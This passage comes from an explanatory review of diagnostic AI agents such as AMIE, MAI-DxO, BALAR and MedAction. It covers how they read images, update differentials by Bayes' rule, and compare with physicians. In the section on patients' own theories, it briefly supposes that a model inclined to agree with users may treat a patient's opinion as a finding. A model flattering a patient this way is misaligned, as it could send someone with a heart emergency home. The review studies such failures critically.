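A model's description of an image may still draw more on the conversation than on the image. The patient with the rash had already described her spots when AMIE replied that it could see small, raised, red spots in a linear pattern, "as you described". Its state then lists the linear pattern as visually confirmed, which helped raise scabies to "probable". The description may well be accurate, but a model that had just processed the patient's message could produce the same sentence from a blurred photograph. If AMIE's description came from her message, it counted one observation twice, as INTERNIST-I did with bilirubin. Developers could check for this by having the model describe the photograph before they give it the conversation.

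### How a misreading becomes a fact

A phrase such as "visually confirmed" leaves no trace of how reliable the reading was. To see why this matters, suppose the patient with chest pain sends a heart tracing. A certain change appears on the tracings of half of all patients with acute coronary syndrome and 5% of the others. The model misjudges this feature 30% of the time, whether the change is there or not. (These figures are invented, like the starting probability of 10%.)

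| Model's reading | Probability of the emergency if the agent takes the reading as fact | Probability if the agent allows for misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 53% | 15% |
| Change absent | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The right-hand column comes from Bayes' rule, with the chance of each reading in place of the chance of each true finding. For patients without the emergency, the model reports no change in $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68$ of cases. For patients with it, the figure is 0.50. So

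$$P(\text{emergency} \mid \text{read as absent}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.68} = 0.076$$

With the costs used earlier, the agent should refer the patient if the probability is above 7.4%. An agent that assumes it has read a clear tracing correctly would estimate 5.5% and send him home. One that allows for its own errors would estimate just above 7.4% and refer him. AMIE uses verbal labels, but it can also fail to allow for its own errors.

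The most serious misreading is a hallucinated finding, where the agent reports something that is not in the artifact. Physicians make this error too. In the comparison on 105 scenarios, Saab and Freyberg report no statistically significant difference between the physicians' rate and AMIE's.

### Reading artifacts outside a consultation

Before building the full system, Saab and colleagues tested whether the underlying models could read the artifacts. They compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks.

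| Test | Material | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| SCIN | Skin photographs that members of the US public contributed through Google Search | List probable diagnoses |
| PTB-XL | Ten-second heart recordings, drawn as images | List up to ten probable diagnoses |
| ECG-QA | The same kind of heart image, with a question | Answer the question exactly |
| ClinicalDoc-QA | 81 clinical notes, shown as page images | Find a stated fact, such as a haemoglobin result and its normal range |

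Gemini 2.0 Flash performed about as well as or better than the larger 1.5 Pro on all four, which is partly why it became the basis for AMIE. Saab and colleagues judged it reliable on skin photographs and documents. They found that it had more difficulty with heart tracings, but described its performance there as sufficient for a baseline.

The documents were the easiest material because the answer was written on the page. Laboratory reports also print a normal range beside each result. In the consultation about tiredness, AMIE only had to notice that the thyroid-stimulating hormone was above its range and the two thyroid hormones were below theirs, which means the thyroid gland itself is producing too little hormone.

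A heart tracing has no such labels, and the test made reading one even harder. The original recordings are digital signals, but patients share pictures, so the team converted the signals into images of the usual printout, which lost some fine detail. The model also had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. These conditions are realistic for a patient at home, but they mean the results cannot be compared directly with those of specialized programs that read the raw signal.

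The weakness also appeared in whole consultations. In the simulations with heart tracings, the full system's leading diagnosis was usually wrong, and its top ten included the correct one in only 61% of cases, even though AMIE had questioned the patient and seen the tracing. The top-10 figure was 98% for clinical documents and 74% for the SCIN photographs. Some of the misses on the photographs may reflect doubtful labels, because the dermatologists who labelled the photographs often gave several possible diagnoses with different degrees of confidence.

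Saab and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash (trained it further) on simulated consultations and on questions about all three kinds of artifact. Diagnostic accuracy rose significantly for heart tracings but not for skin photographs or documents. They give conflicting results for management plans in heart cases. In the main discussion, they report worse plans for both skin and heart cases, but in the caption to the results, they report better plans for heart cases. They kept the original model, partly so that they could easily replace it with newer ones.

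Those newer models are now available, but few studies test them on the artifacts that patients send. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, paediatricians rated general-purpose chatbots' answers about children's rashes. The study suggests using the chatbots under supervision, for example as a diagnostic checklist, and cautions against extending its findings to specialist skin assessment. AMIE's video version provides more detailed evidence on recent models.

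### Images with and without the conversation

Saab and colleagues also measured how much conversation adds to an image or document. They compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, which diagnosed from the artifact alone, with AMIE, which could also question a simulated patient. Accuracy was markedly higher with the conversation, and it improved on all four datasets: two of skin photographs, one of heart tracings and one of documents.

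That fits how doctors use such evidence. A line of red spots could have several causes, and a contagious one is much more likely if the patient's husband has also begun to itch. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the conversation. The model with only the image answered immediately, while AMIE had both the conversation and the state-aware framework, which had raised accuracy even when the versions with and without it could both talk to the patient.

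The invented symptoms in the heart cases are a further problem because they would make the diagnosis easier to reach through conversation than a real patient's account would. The gain on the skin datasets is more convincing because those datasets included patients' own symptoms and histories.

Tests that use published cases avoid the invented histories. *AgentClinic* tests models on 120 diagnostic challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the model must question a simulated patient and interpret an image. The cases are real, pathologists confirmed each diagnosis, and the model gets no answer options. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available.

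### Tests that cost money

A photograph takes the patient a minute, but a scan can cost hundreds of dollars and some tests carry a risk of injury. The net-value rule of Dong and colleagues still applies, as long as the cost $c$ differs from test to test. The rule also limits how much a test can be worth. Once the patient with chest pain has said that effort does not bring on the pain, sending him home has an expected loss of 2.5, on a scale where an unnecessary referral has a loss of 8. Even a perfect test could reduce the expected loss by no more than 2.5, so the agent should not order a test whose $c$ is higher than that, however accurate it is.

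*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a study from Microsoft, estimates the monetary cost of such choices. Its benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step investigations. The agent starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. If the agent orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so the agent can't infer from a missing result that it is on the wrong track. At the end, SDBench checks the diagnosis and adds up the estimated cost of the tests and physician visits.

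The same study introduces MAI-DxO, a program in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps the differential and its probabilities, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between the candidate diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that could refute it, much as MedClarify does with its questions. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's requests for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

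| Who investigated | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | about 20% | about $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, watching costs | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, aiming for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel's main benefit was lower cost. It matched the accuracy of o3 alone for less than a third of the cost, which suggests that o3 by itself ordered many tests that did not change its answer. Other models gained more in accuracy, and the average improvement across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. The final increase in accuracy, from 79.9% to 85.5%, cost an extra $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the correct diagnosis changes for the patient, which SDBench does not measure.

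The comparison with physicians is much weaker than the comparison between o3 and MAI-DxO. The physicians were generalists, and the study barred them from consulting search engines, reference works or colleagues. In practice, a generalist with a case this unusual would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. Their 20% accuracy therefore shows how hard the cases are to diagnose from memory, but it is weak evidence of how patients fare in a clinic.

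The choice of cases also favours an agent that suspects rare diseases. Every SDBench patient has a serious and unusual illness, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would order the same tests for a patient with a cold. The price of a test also doesn't include the harm from an invasive procedure or a false alarm. Wu and colleagues avoid the bias towards rare diseases by testing on records of real emergency patients.

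### Three agents on a video call

In chat, AMIE sees only what the patient chooses to send, but on a video call evidence arrives all the time, often without a request, as when the patient coughs, winces or runs out of breath mid-sentence. The agent can also ask the patient to move, then watch what happens. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE that does this.

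Speed is the main difficulty. A patient on a call expects a reply within a few seconds, which is too little time for careful reasoning about the diagnosis or the video. The system therefore divides the work among three agents that run at the same time, using Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- The Talker speaks with the patient. It replies after a pause in the patient's speech, with little computation, and looks only at the last five seconds of video.
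- The Planner keeps the internal state: a summary of the symptoms, the differential, a management plan and a list of goals for the conversation. It updates them in the background, at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception agent studies a longer stretch of sound and video and keeps a running list of what it has noticed. A dry cough in the first minute stays on the list after the Talker's five seconds have passed.

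Before each reply, the Talker reads the latest entries from the other two. This cut the average delay to 2.6 seconds, from 21.4 seconds in an earlier prototype whose parts ran one after another. However, the Talker may reply using slightly outdated information. Nagda and colleagues limit this by having the Planner set broad goals that seldom change and by instructing the Talker to handle discrepancies.

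A guided examination starts as one of the Planner's goals, such as having the patient show how far a painful shoulder moves. The Talker gives the instructions, the Perception agent records what it sees, and the Planner revises the differential and the remaining goals. In one consultation, AMIE guides an actor through a test for pronator drift. The patient holds both arms out with palms up and eyes closed. If one arm sinks and turns inward, that suggests weakness on one side, as after a stroke.

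The Talker responds only to speech, so it can't interrupt when it sees a patient doing a movement incorrectly. In one case, the patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. This is the kind of misreading described earlier, because AMIE could record a normal left knee in its state as a normal right one.

An agent cannot assess some findings over video, such as heart sounds that need a stethoscope. Nagda and colleagues catalogued signs and examinations and graded how well a doctor can assess each one remotely. For those that nobody can assess remotely, the agent should recommend an in-person examination and not report a finding it has no evidence for, such as clear lungs after a video call.

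### What the video agent sees and misses

The team tested perception separately with 500 short scenes. Colleagues acted out 217 of them, and the rest came from online videos of real patients. A language model scored the agent's response to each scene. The Talker alone scored 42%, adding the Perception agent raised this to 58%, and the full system reached 59%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the Perception agent, which uses a stronger model and has more time to process each scene.

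Scores for individual signs varied widely around the averages. With the Perception agent, the score for visible changes in the abdomen, such as swelling, rose from 33% to 88%, and for eyelid problems from 56% to 91%. The Planner helped more where the agent had to interpret a movement, raising the score for poor balance and unsteady walking from 32% to 54%. But the system scored only 29% on mood and facial expression, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can help distinguish an inner ear problem from a stroke in a dizzy patient.

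The agent also sometimes noticed a problem, such as poor sound, but did not ask the patient to fix it. It scored 46% on lighting, camera position and similar matters. In chat, the corresponding step is asking for a second photograph in better light, so an agent that can judge an image's quality may still not ask for a better one.

These scenes were sometimes artificial, and Nagda and colleagues used the scores mainly to compare versions of their own system. In their longer simulated consultations, the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%, but the agent received written captions describing the simulated patient's movements. The test therefore measured whether the agent asked for the right examination and used the result, but not whether it could recognize the movements visually.

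### Video against physicians and against text

The main study used 100 scenarios, and an actor played each one three times: with AMIE on video, with AMIE in text chat and with one of ten primary care physicians on video. The primary care physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face. Another 20 physicians scored the consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each case.

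| Measure | AMIE on video | Physicians on video |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist: history | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist: observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist: all items | 83% | 68% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. The largest difference was in observation and examination. The physicians often relied on questions, perhaps because they are used to examining patients in person, while AMIE regularly led patients through movements step by step. Consultations lasted about nine minutes in both groups. The setting was more familiar to physicians than the one in the earlier AMIE studies, where they could only type.

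AMIE's lead in diagnosis is harder to attribute to the consultation itself, because AMIE wrote its final differential after each call by combining several drafts, using more computation than it could while talking. The scoring was also not fully blind, since AMIE's synthetic voice is easy to recognize. The actors tended to prefer the physicians for rapport, but the difference was not significant.

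Comparing AMIE on video with AMIE in text chat shows what video contributed. The overall checklist score was 83% on video and 75% in text chat, with the largest difference in observation and examination. The actors also preferred video and felt better understood. Diagnostic accuracy was about the same in both, so seeing and examining the patient improved the consultation but did not detectably improve the diagnosis. This is what older studies would predict, since they found that the history alone was enough to make most diagnoses.

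The scenarios may also have given video little chance to help. The actors could show only signs that a healthy person can imitate, so the team excluded skin diseases, for which an image is often essential. The team also did not set out to write cases that a text-only agent would fail. Nagda and colleagues suggest that video may help most when a patient's words and appearance disagree, as when someone names one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. The same would be true if the patient with chest pain wrote that he felt fine while sweating and struggling for breath.

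## How the differential changes when evidence arrives

New evidence helps the patient only if the agent changes its differential by roughly the right amount. In AMIE, the language model writes a new differential from the whole conversation for each update. In CaRDI, a program updates the existing probabilities by Bayes' rule. MedClarify combines the two methods by having a language model propose the diseases and a program update their probabilities.

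### Rewriting the differential or updating it

A model that rewrites the differential can add a disease nobody had considered and reinterpret the patient's earlier answers. Suppose the patient with chest pain mentions late in the conversation that he started a job lifting boxes three weeks ago. His earlier statement that effort brings on the pain now fits a muscle strain better than it did, and a model that rereads the conversation can take that into account. A system that applies Bayes' rule can do so only if someone has supplied the likelihoods for that combination of facts.

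But nothing forces the model to derive the new differential from the old one and the latest answer. It may repeat its first diagnosis because most of the conversation is already about it, an error doctors call anchoring. It may drop a disease when the evidence gives no reason to, or produce different lists when the same facts arrive in a different order. It may also contradict earlier answers, as models often did in BED-LLM's 20 Questions tests.

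Updating by Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the answers arrive in, and anyone can check how much each answer changed each disease's probability. But if the likelihoods are wrong, the new probabilities will be wrong too. The rule also cannot add a disease that is missing from the differential, and it counts a repeated answer as new evidence.

### A heart tracing after the answer about effort

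Suppose the patient has said that effort brings on his pain, so the probabilities are 0.30 for reflux, 0.30 for a strain and 0.40 for acute coronary syndrome. He now sends a heart tracing. As before, a certain change appears on the tracings of half of patients with the syndrome and 5% of the others, but this time we assume the agent reads the tracing correctly.

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{syndrome} \mid \text{abnormal}) &= \frac{0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.20}{0.23} = 0.87\\
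P(\text{syndrome} \mid \text{normal}) &= \frac{0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.20}{0.77} = 0.26
\end{aligned}
$$

An abnormal tracing makes the syndrome very likely, but a normal one still leaves about a one-in-four chance of it. An abnormal tracing is stronger evidence because it is ten times as common with the syndrome as without it, while a normal tracing is about half as common with the syndrome as without it. With the costs used earlier, the agent should refer the patient whenever the probability is above 7.4%, so it should still refer after a normal tracing. Even if repeated tracings of the same heart were independent evidence, which they are not, it would take four normal ones in a row to bring the probability below 7.4%.

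The normal tracing changes the leading diagnosis to a tie between reflux and strain, each at 0.37. An agent that reported only these two would seem to have ruled out the emergency.

### Counting one answer twice

Suppose the patient says early on that climbing stairs brings on his pain, and later that he had to stop while carrying shopping uphill. Both remarks are evidence of the same fact, that effort brings on the pain. If the program treats the second remark as new evidence, it multiplies by the likelihoods for effort a second time.

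| Evidence counted | Reflux | Strain | Acute coronary syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Yes to effort | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Yes to effort, counted twice | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Yes to effort, then a normal tracing | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Yes to effort, counted twice, then a normal tracing | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The repeated answer nearly doubles the probability of the emergency, although it adds no new information. The later evidence doesn't correct this. Even after a normal tracing, the probability is 0.65 instead of 0.26.

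Here the mistake causes unnecessary alarm, but it can also hide a real danger. If the patient says twice that effort does not bring on the pain, the probability falls to 0.6% instead of 2.5%. With the more cautious referral threshold of 1.6% from the earlier example, the agent would wrongly send him home.

To avoid this, the program needs the probability of the second answer given both the disease and the first answer, $P(a_2 \mid D_i, a_1)$. A patient who has trouble on the stairs will probably have trouble carrying shopping uphill whatever the cause, so the second answer is about equally likely under every disease and hardly changes the probabilities of the diseases. These conditional probabilities are even harder to find than ordinary likelihoods, so a simpler precaution is to record each fact once and update only when a fact changes.

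A model that rewrites text can make a similar mistake without any arithmetic. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested how well three language models preserve uncertainty when they summarize or revise clinical documents. All three kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the uncertain statements they retained into definite ones, and a more cautious prompt helped only slightly. AMIE updates its profile and differential repeatedly during a consultation, so "possible" could become "confirmed" with no new evidence. The study did not test records that are updated repeatedly, so it shows only that the risk is plausible.

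### BALAR and replies in the patient's own words

Bayes' rule needs an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no, but a patient may reply "maybe a bit, on the stairs". Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, describe a system that converts such replies into weights. It works as follows:

1. Before the conversation, a language model lists several factors that could separate the possible answers, each with a few values. For a headache, one factor is the trigger pattern, which can be acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each value likely, neutral or unlikely, and a program converts the labels into probabilities.
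2. The model writes a set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers that the patient never sees. It labels how likely each answer is under each value of each factor, and the program converts these labels into likelihoods.
3. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and the patient replies freely.
4. The model labels how well the reply fits each answer on the hidden list. The program converts these labels into weights, uses them to average the likelihoods of the listed answers, and applies Bayes' rule.
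5. If the remaining questions seem unlikely to remove enough uncertainty in the rounds left, the model adds a new factor and new questions.
6. Once one diagnosis is probable enough, or the rounds run out, the model writes the final answer from the most probable combination of values and the full conversation.

The conversion in step 4 is easiest to follow with the patient's chest pain, treating the three diseases as the possible values. Suppose the reply "maybe a bit, on the stairs" gets a weight of 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. (These weights are invented.) The likelihood of the reply under each disease is then

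$$0.7 \times P(\text{yes} \mid D_i) + 0.3 \times P(\text{no} \mid D_i)$$

This gives 0.34 for reflux, 0.38 for a strain and 0.62 for acute coronary syndrome. From the starting probabilities, the hedged reply raises the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 10% to 16%, while a plain yes would raise it to 40%. If the patient says he doesn't know, that reply fits yes and no equally well, so the probabilities stay the same.

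Three labels are a coarse scale, however, so "Every time I climb the stairs" and "usually, I suppose" might both count as likely to mean yes. BALAR also assumes that its factors are independent, but the model that proposes them may produce factors that overlap. If it lists both "what sets off the pain" and "whether exertion matters", one reply about the stairs can raise the probability of the same diagnosis through both factors, which again counts the same evidence twice.

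Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on 140 multiple-choice patient cases, with another language model playing the patient. Using Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR got 73.6% right. The best comparison method got about 56%, and the same model with all the patient's information got 83.6%. These figures somewhat overstate BALAR's performance because they come from the settings that did best on the same cases. When the team chose the settings on half the cases and tested on the rest, BALAR beat the strongest alternative in four of six combinations of model and dataset. The datasets also included detective stories and puzzles.

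With a limit of ten questions, BALAR's accuracy was 67.9%. It fell to 61.4% when the language model chose the questions itself, and to 58.6% when BALAR could not add new factors. With only 140 cases, it is uncertain which change lowers accuracy more, but both losses suggest that a fixed starting list lowers it substantially. The results also depend on the model that assigns the labels. A 7-billion-parameter model scored only 50.7% with the same settings.

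In BALAR's last step, the language model rereads the conversation before giving its final answer, so the answer doesn't come directly from the calculated probabilities. Rereading can correct a mistake in the calculation, but it can also lead the model to override a correct result.

### MedAction and tests that settle nothing

*MedAction* lets the language model revise the diagnosis itself and trains it to do so better. Its developers examined 222 cases that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had worked through, and found errors in 155. The model sometimes kept its first diagnosis despite contrary results, or jumped between unrelated diseases. In longer cases, it lost track of which tests it had ordered and what they had shown.

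The developers turned 2,896 published case reports into practice cases. The model starts with the complaint, history and physical examination, then orders tests. For each test, a program returns the result from the report or marks the test as unavailable. At every turn, the model must write a ranked differential with its confidence in each disease, name the main remaining uncertainty, and choose tests that address it.

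Training only on the steps described in the reports gave no improvement over prompting the untrained model to work in the same structured way. In these "gold" examples, every test gives a useful result and the investigation never takes a wrong turn. The model learned the format but got stuck when a case did not go smoothly.

The developers therefore had two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, investigate the cases without knowing the diagnosis. Their attempts included unavailable tests, inconclusive results and changes of direction. Two checks then removed the poor examples:

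- The distance check counts the links in a medical knowledge graph between the leading diagnosis and the correct one. It finds the last turn at which the leader was at least as close to the truth as the first guess, and cuts everything after it. If there is no such turn after the first, it discards the whole attempt.
- The evidence check looks at which diseases joined or left the differential after a round of tests. If they have little connection with those tests, it removes the turn that ordered them.

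These checks favour changes connected to the evidence, but they do not test whether a change is the right size. A model that dropped acute coronary syndrome after one normal heart tracing could pass the evidence check, because heart tracings are closely connected with that disease. In our example, the syndrome should have stayed on the list at 0.26.

The developers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining examples. The table shows how often each model reached the correct diagnosis while ordering its own tests.

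| Model | MedR-Bench | MedAction-300-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 51% | 46% |
| Small model after training | 74% | 69% |
| Baichuan-M3, one of its teachers | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 82% |

A clinician who did not know which model was which reviewed 100 of the harder cases. With training, the small model's accuracy rose from 44% to 66%, and the share of its tests that were redundant fell from 49% to 18%. The gain combines better revision with better choice of tests. GPT-5.4 did even better without this training, so a strong general model may need it less.

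The practice cases are also artificial because a test counts as "unavailable" when the original report doesn't mention it, not when a clinic lacks the equipment or the patient has declined. The model may therefore learn which tests the reports tend to mention.

### Script concordance tests

A model can reach the correct diagnosis even if it misjudged some of the evidence. Medical educators test this judgment more directly with script concordance tests. Each question gives a scenario, a possible diagnosis and a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how closely the answers agree with those of an expert panel. For the patient who has pain on effort, a normal ECG might make acute coronary syndrome less likely (−1), but not much less likely (−2).

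*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint from February 2025, tested four models on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or outperformed medical students on several of the tests, but did not reach the level of senior residents or experienced physicians. o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, even though it reasons at length before answering and usually does better on other medical tests.

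The published version of the study also included newer models. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that overconfidence was a main reason for the poor results. In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, the researcher Liam McCoy says that advanced models overrate trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. An agent that treats every new fact as important will change its differential unnecessarily, which could be as harmful as anchoring.

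These questions are separate, whereas in a consultation each revision starts from the last one. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests models as evidence accumulates, using 194 cases from real emergency department records. At each step, the model rates from −2 to +2 how a new finding changes the likelihood of each disease on a list of three to five. The scoring penalizes a one-point error, such as +1 instead of +2, a quarter as much as a complete reversal from +2 to −2.

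Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude 4.5 Thinking, and conclude that the tasks reveal failures on real cases in more detail than existing benchmarks do. But the right answer is often debatable. Two emergency physicians who rated the steps independently gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A model that differs from the experts by one point may therefore have made a reasonable judgment, while a rating in the opposite direction from theirs is much stronger evidence of a mistake.

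Revision seems to be particularly hard when the right disease is not yet on the list. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked how models changed their differentials during simulated oral exams. A model's skill at removing and keeping diagnoses correlated significantly with all three measures of its final performance. The correlation was weaker for adding diagnoses, which the study describes as the more challenging task. This difficulty fits with BALAR's loss of accuracy when it couldn't add factors.

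Some newer models are also weak at the start of a case, when the list of possible diagnoses is still open. A researcher on a comparison published by Mass General Brigham concluded that models are "great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete" but struggle when there is little information. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest overall scores, at 78%, and newer models generally did better than older ones. The failures were therefore shrinking but persisted in models released in 2025. GPT-5.4's performance on the MedAction cases suggests further progress, but it does not show whether the model adjusts its confidence by the right amount after each result.

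### Anchoring and lost accuracy over a long conversation

A longer conversation gives the agent more evidence, but also more chances to forget or misjudge it. The models that Fang and colleagues tested lost accuracy by answering too early. In MedAction's longer cases, the model forgot earlier evidence, so the system keeps a full list of tests and results but only the last two turns of the model's reasoning. BALAR's accuracy on patient cases rose steadily as the team extended the conversation from 5 rounds to 25, so a long conversation doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the system keeps track of the evidence.

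Brodeur and colleagues examined the same question with real patients. After the clinic study, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract AMIE's differential and stated probabilities at every turn and compare each list with the patient's final diagnosis. They separated the 55 conversations in which AMIE's leading diagnosis proved correct from the other 43.

In the successful conversations, the differential was already fairly accurate after the first turn and improved with more questions. In the unsuccessful ones, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Yet in both groups, AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis rose and the entropy of its differential fell. Uncertainty did not differ significantly between the groups.

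Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure, a common error in which a physician settles on a diagnosis too soon. The lack of improvement is partly a result of how they divided the conversations, because the unsuccessful ones were by definition those that ended with the wrong leading diagnosis. Some of those patients may also have needed a test that no conversation could replace. But neither explanation accounts for the rising confidence. If the leading diagnosis is wrong and the patient's answers don't help, the probabilities should stay spread out. AMIE's confidence instead rose during the conversation, so a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence would have ended many of these conversations with the wrong diagnosis.

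### When the patient has a theory

Patients often arrive with their own explanation. Suppose the patient with chest pain writes, "I looked it up and I'm sure it's acid reflux." By Bayes' rule, this should raise the probability of reflux only if patients with reflux say it more often than patients with the other diseases. Patients with a heart emergency may be just as likely to say it, in which case the remark should leave the differential unchanged. The facts behind the patient's explanation, such as relief from antacids, are separate evidence and may deserve some weight.

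A program with a fixed table of likelihoods would ignore the patient's opinion unless the table had an entry for it. A model that rewrites the differential from the conversation rereads that opinion at each update. If the model tends to agree with users, it may come to treat the opinion as a finding.

The clinic study provides little evidence on how AMIE handles this. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from presenting evidence they had found on the internet. Such evidence can affect the safety of a model's answers. Some supervising physicians raised a related concern, that AMIE might give too much support to an anxious patient's fears, though they had not seen this happen.

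### Looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis

AMIE's main safeguard against anchoring is its validation step, in which it asks questions that could support or count against the diseases on its list. In the clinic version, this step also aims to distinguish between the remaining candidates and revise them if necessary. For the patient who has called his pain acid reflux, AMIE could ask whether it gets worse after meals, which would support reflux, and whether it comes on when he climbs stairs on an empty stomach, which could count against it.

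AMIE chooses these questions based on the diseases already on its list, so if the correct disease is missing, it may spend the whole phase comparing wrong candidates. MedClarify's candidate question about unlisted diseases reduces this risk. AMIE is also instructed to look for contrary evidence, but it may not give that evidence enough weight.

In Saab and colleagues' study with patient actors, specialists marked the consultations in which AMIE or a physician reported a finding that was not in the photograph, tracing or document. Both AMIE and the physicians diagnosed less accurately in those consultations, but the physicians' accuracy dropped significantly more. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning or repeated checks may help it recover from a misreading.

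This is possible, but AMIE's mistakes may simply have been less important or occurred in easier cases. Saab and colleagues did not test AMIE with only the validation step removed, so the step's contribution is unknown. Validation is not sufficient, since the version of AMIE used in the unsuccessful clinic conversations had a separate validation phase and still became more confident in wrong diagnoses.

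### New information after the plan

A patient may remember something important only after hearing the diagnosis. Under Bayes' rule, it makes no difference when a fact arrives, but in a system with fixed phases it can matter a great deal. Saab and colleagues acknowledge this for an allergy that comes up after the plan.

In the last phase, AMIE answers follow-up questions but has no step for writing a new differential or plan. It may update the patient profile, and it bases its replies on the conversation, the profile, and the differential and plan it has already presented. If the patient mentions a penicillin allergy during this phase, AMIE can respond to it in the chat, but the framework does not require it to recheck every recommendation.

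AMIE's final form for clinicians could take the allergy into account, but by then the patient has already left with the old advice.

The clinic version updates during wrap-up, so it can make a late correction, but only if the model detects that a casual remark changes the decision. An allergy is relatively easy to detect because it conflicts with a named medicine, but a remark that undermines an earlier answer may be harder to detect.

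Suppose the patient with chest pain first said that effort does not bring on the pain. The probability of a heart emergency fell from 10% to 2.5%, and the agent advised him to stay at home. During wrap-up he adds, "To be honest, I haven't climbed any stairs for weeks." His earlier answer now provides almost no evidence, so the probability should return to 10%, above the 7.4% threshold for referral. A program can undo the update by dividing out the likelihoods of the withdrawn answer if it has stored each answer separately. A model that rereads the conversation can undo it without calculation, but only if it treats the new remark as cancelling the earlier answer and reconsiders the advice it has already given.

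## How whole systems performed with patient actors and real patients

Many of the tests described so far used a language model as the patient, but Google has also tested AMIE with people. Saab and colleagues used patient actors to compare primary care physicians with the version of AMIE that reads images and documents. Brodeur and colleagues had an adapted version interview real patients at a Boston clinic.

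### The 105 scenarios

The team compared the system with physicians in an OSCE, as in the 2024 test of the text-only AMIE. They wrote 105 scenarios with two organisations that run such exams in Canada and India. Each scenario centred on a skin photograph from SCIN, an ECG from PTB-XL, or a fictional clinical document written by the exam organisations. Some of the cases were normal.

The team chose photographs and heart tracings whose existing labels were ambiguous, so that a doctor would need both the artifact and the history. Specialists checked that the written history supplied what the image lacked. The actors could upload the artifact if the doctor or AMIE asked for it. Half of the heart tracings and documents were smartphone photographs of a computer screen, to imitate the quality of what patients send.

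The same actor played each scenario twice in the chat window, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which, for a total of 210 consultations. (The preprint lists 25 actors in its abstract but 20, ten in each country, in its section on participants.) After each consultation, AMIE or the physician filled in a form, listing three to ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, a management plan, and the important findings in the artifact. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a panel of 18, then rated each consultation using the transcript, the form and the correct answer.

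### AMIE's scores against the physicians'

AMIE listed the correct diagnosis among its top k more often than the physicians did for every k from 1 to 10, and the overall difference was statistically significant. An auto-rater compared each list with the correct diagnosis.

AMIE also scored better on 29 of 32 general measures, covering areas such as history taking, the management plan and empathy. It scored better on seven of the nine measures specific to artifacts, which cover areas such as whether the doctor interpreted the artifact correctly and explained it to the patient.

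The 29 measures provide fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence because the same people rated the same consultation on many of them. A specialist who liked a consultation probably scored it well on all the measures they rated.

Two published dialogues based on the same scenario suggest one reason the actors preferred AMIE. When the patient sends pictures of her arm, AMIE describes them and relates them to what she has already reported. The physician takes the pictures into account but never mentions them in the chat. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's reply may reassure the patient that the pictures arrived and that the doctor is looking at the right part of her arm. Such reassurance helps the patient, but a physician could offer it by typing one more sentence.

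### Artifact types and poor images

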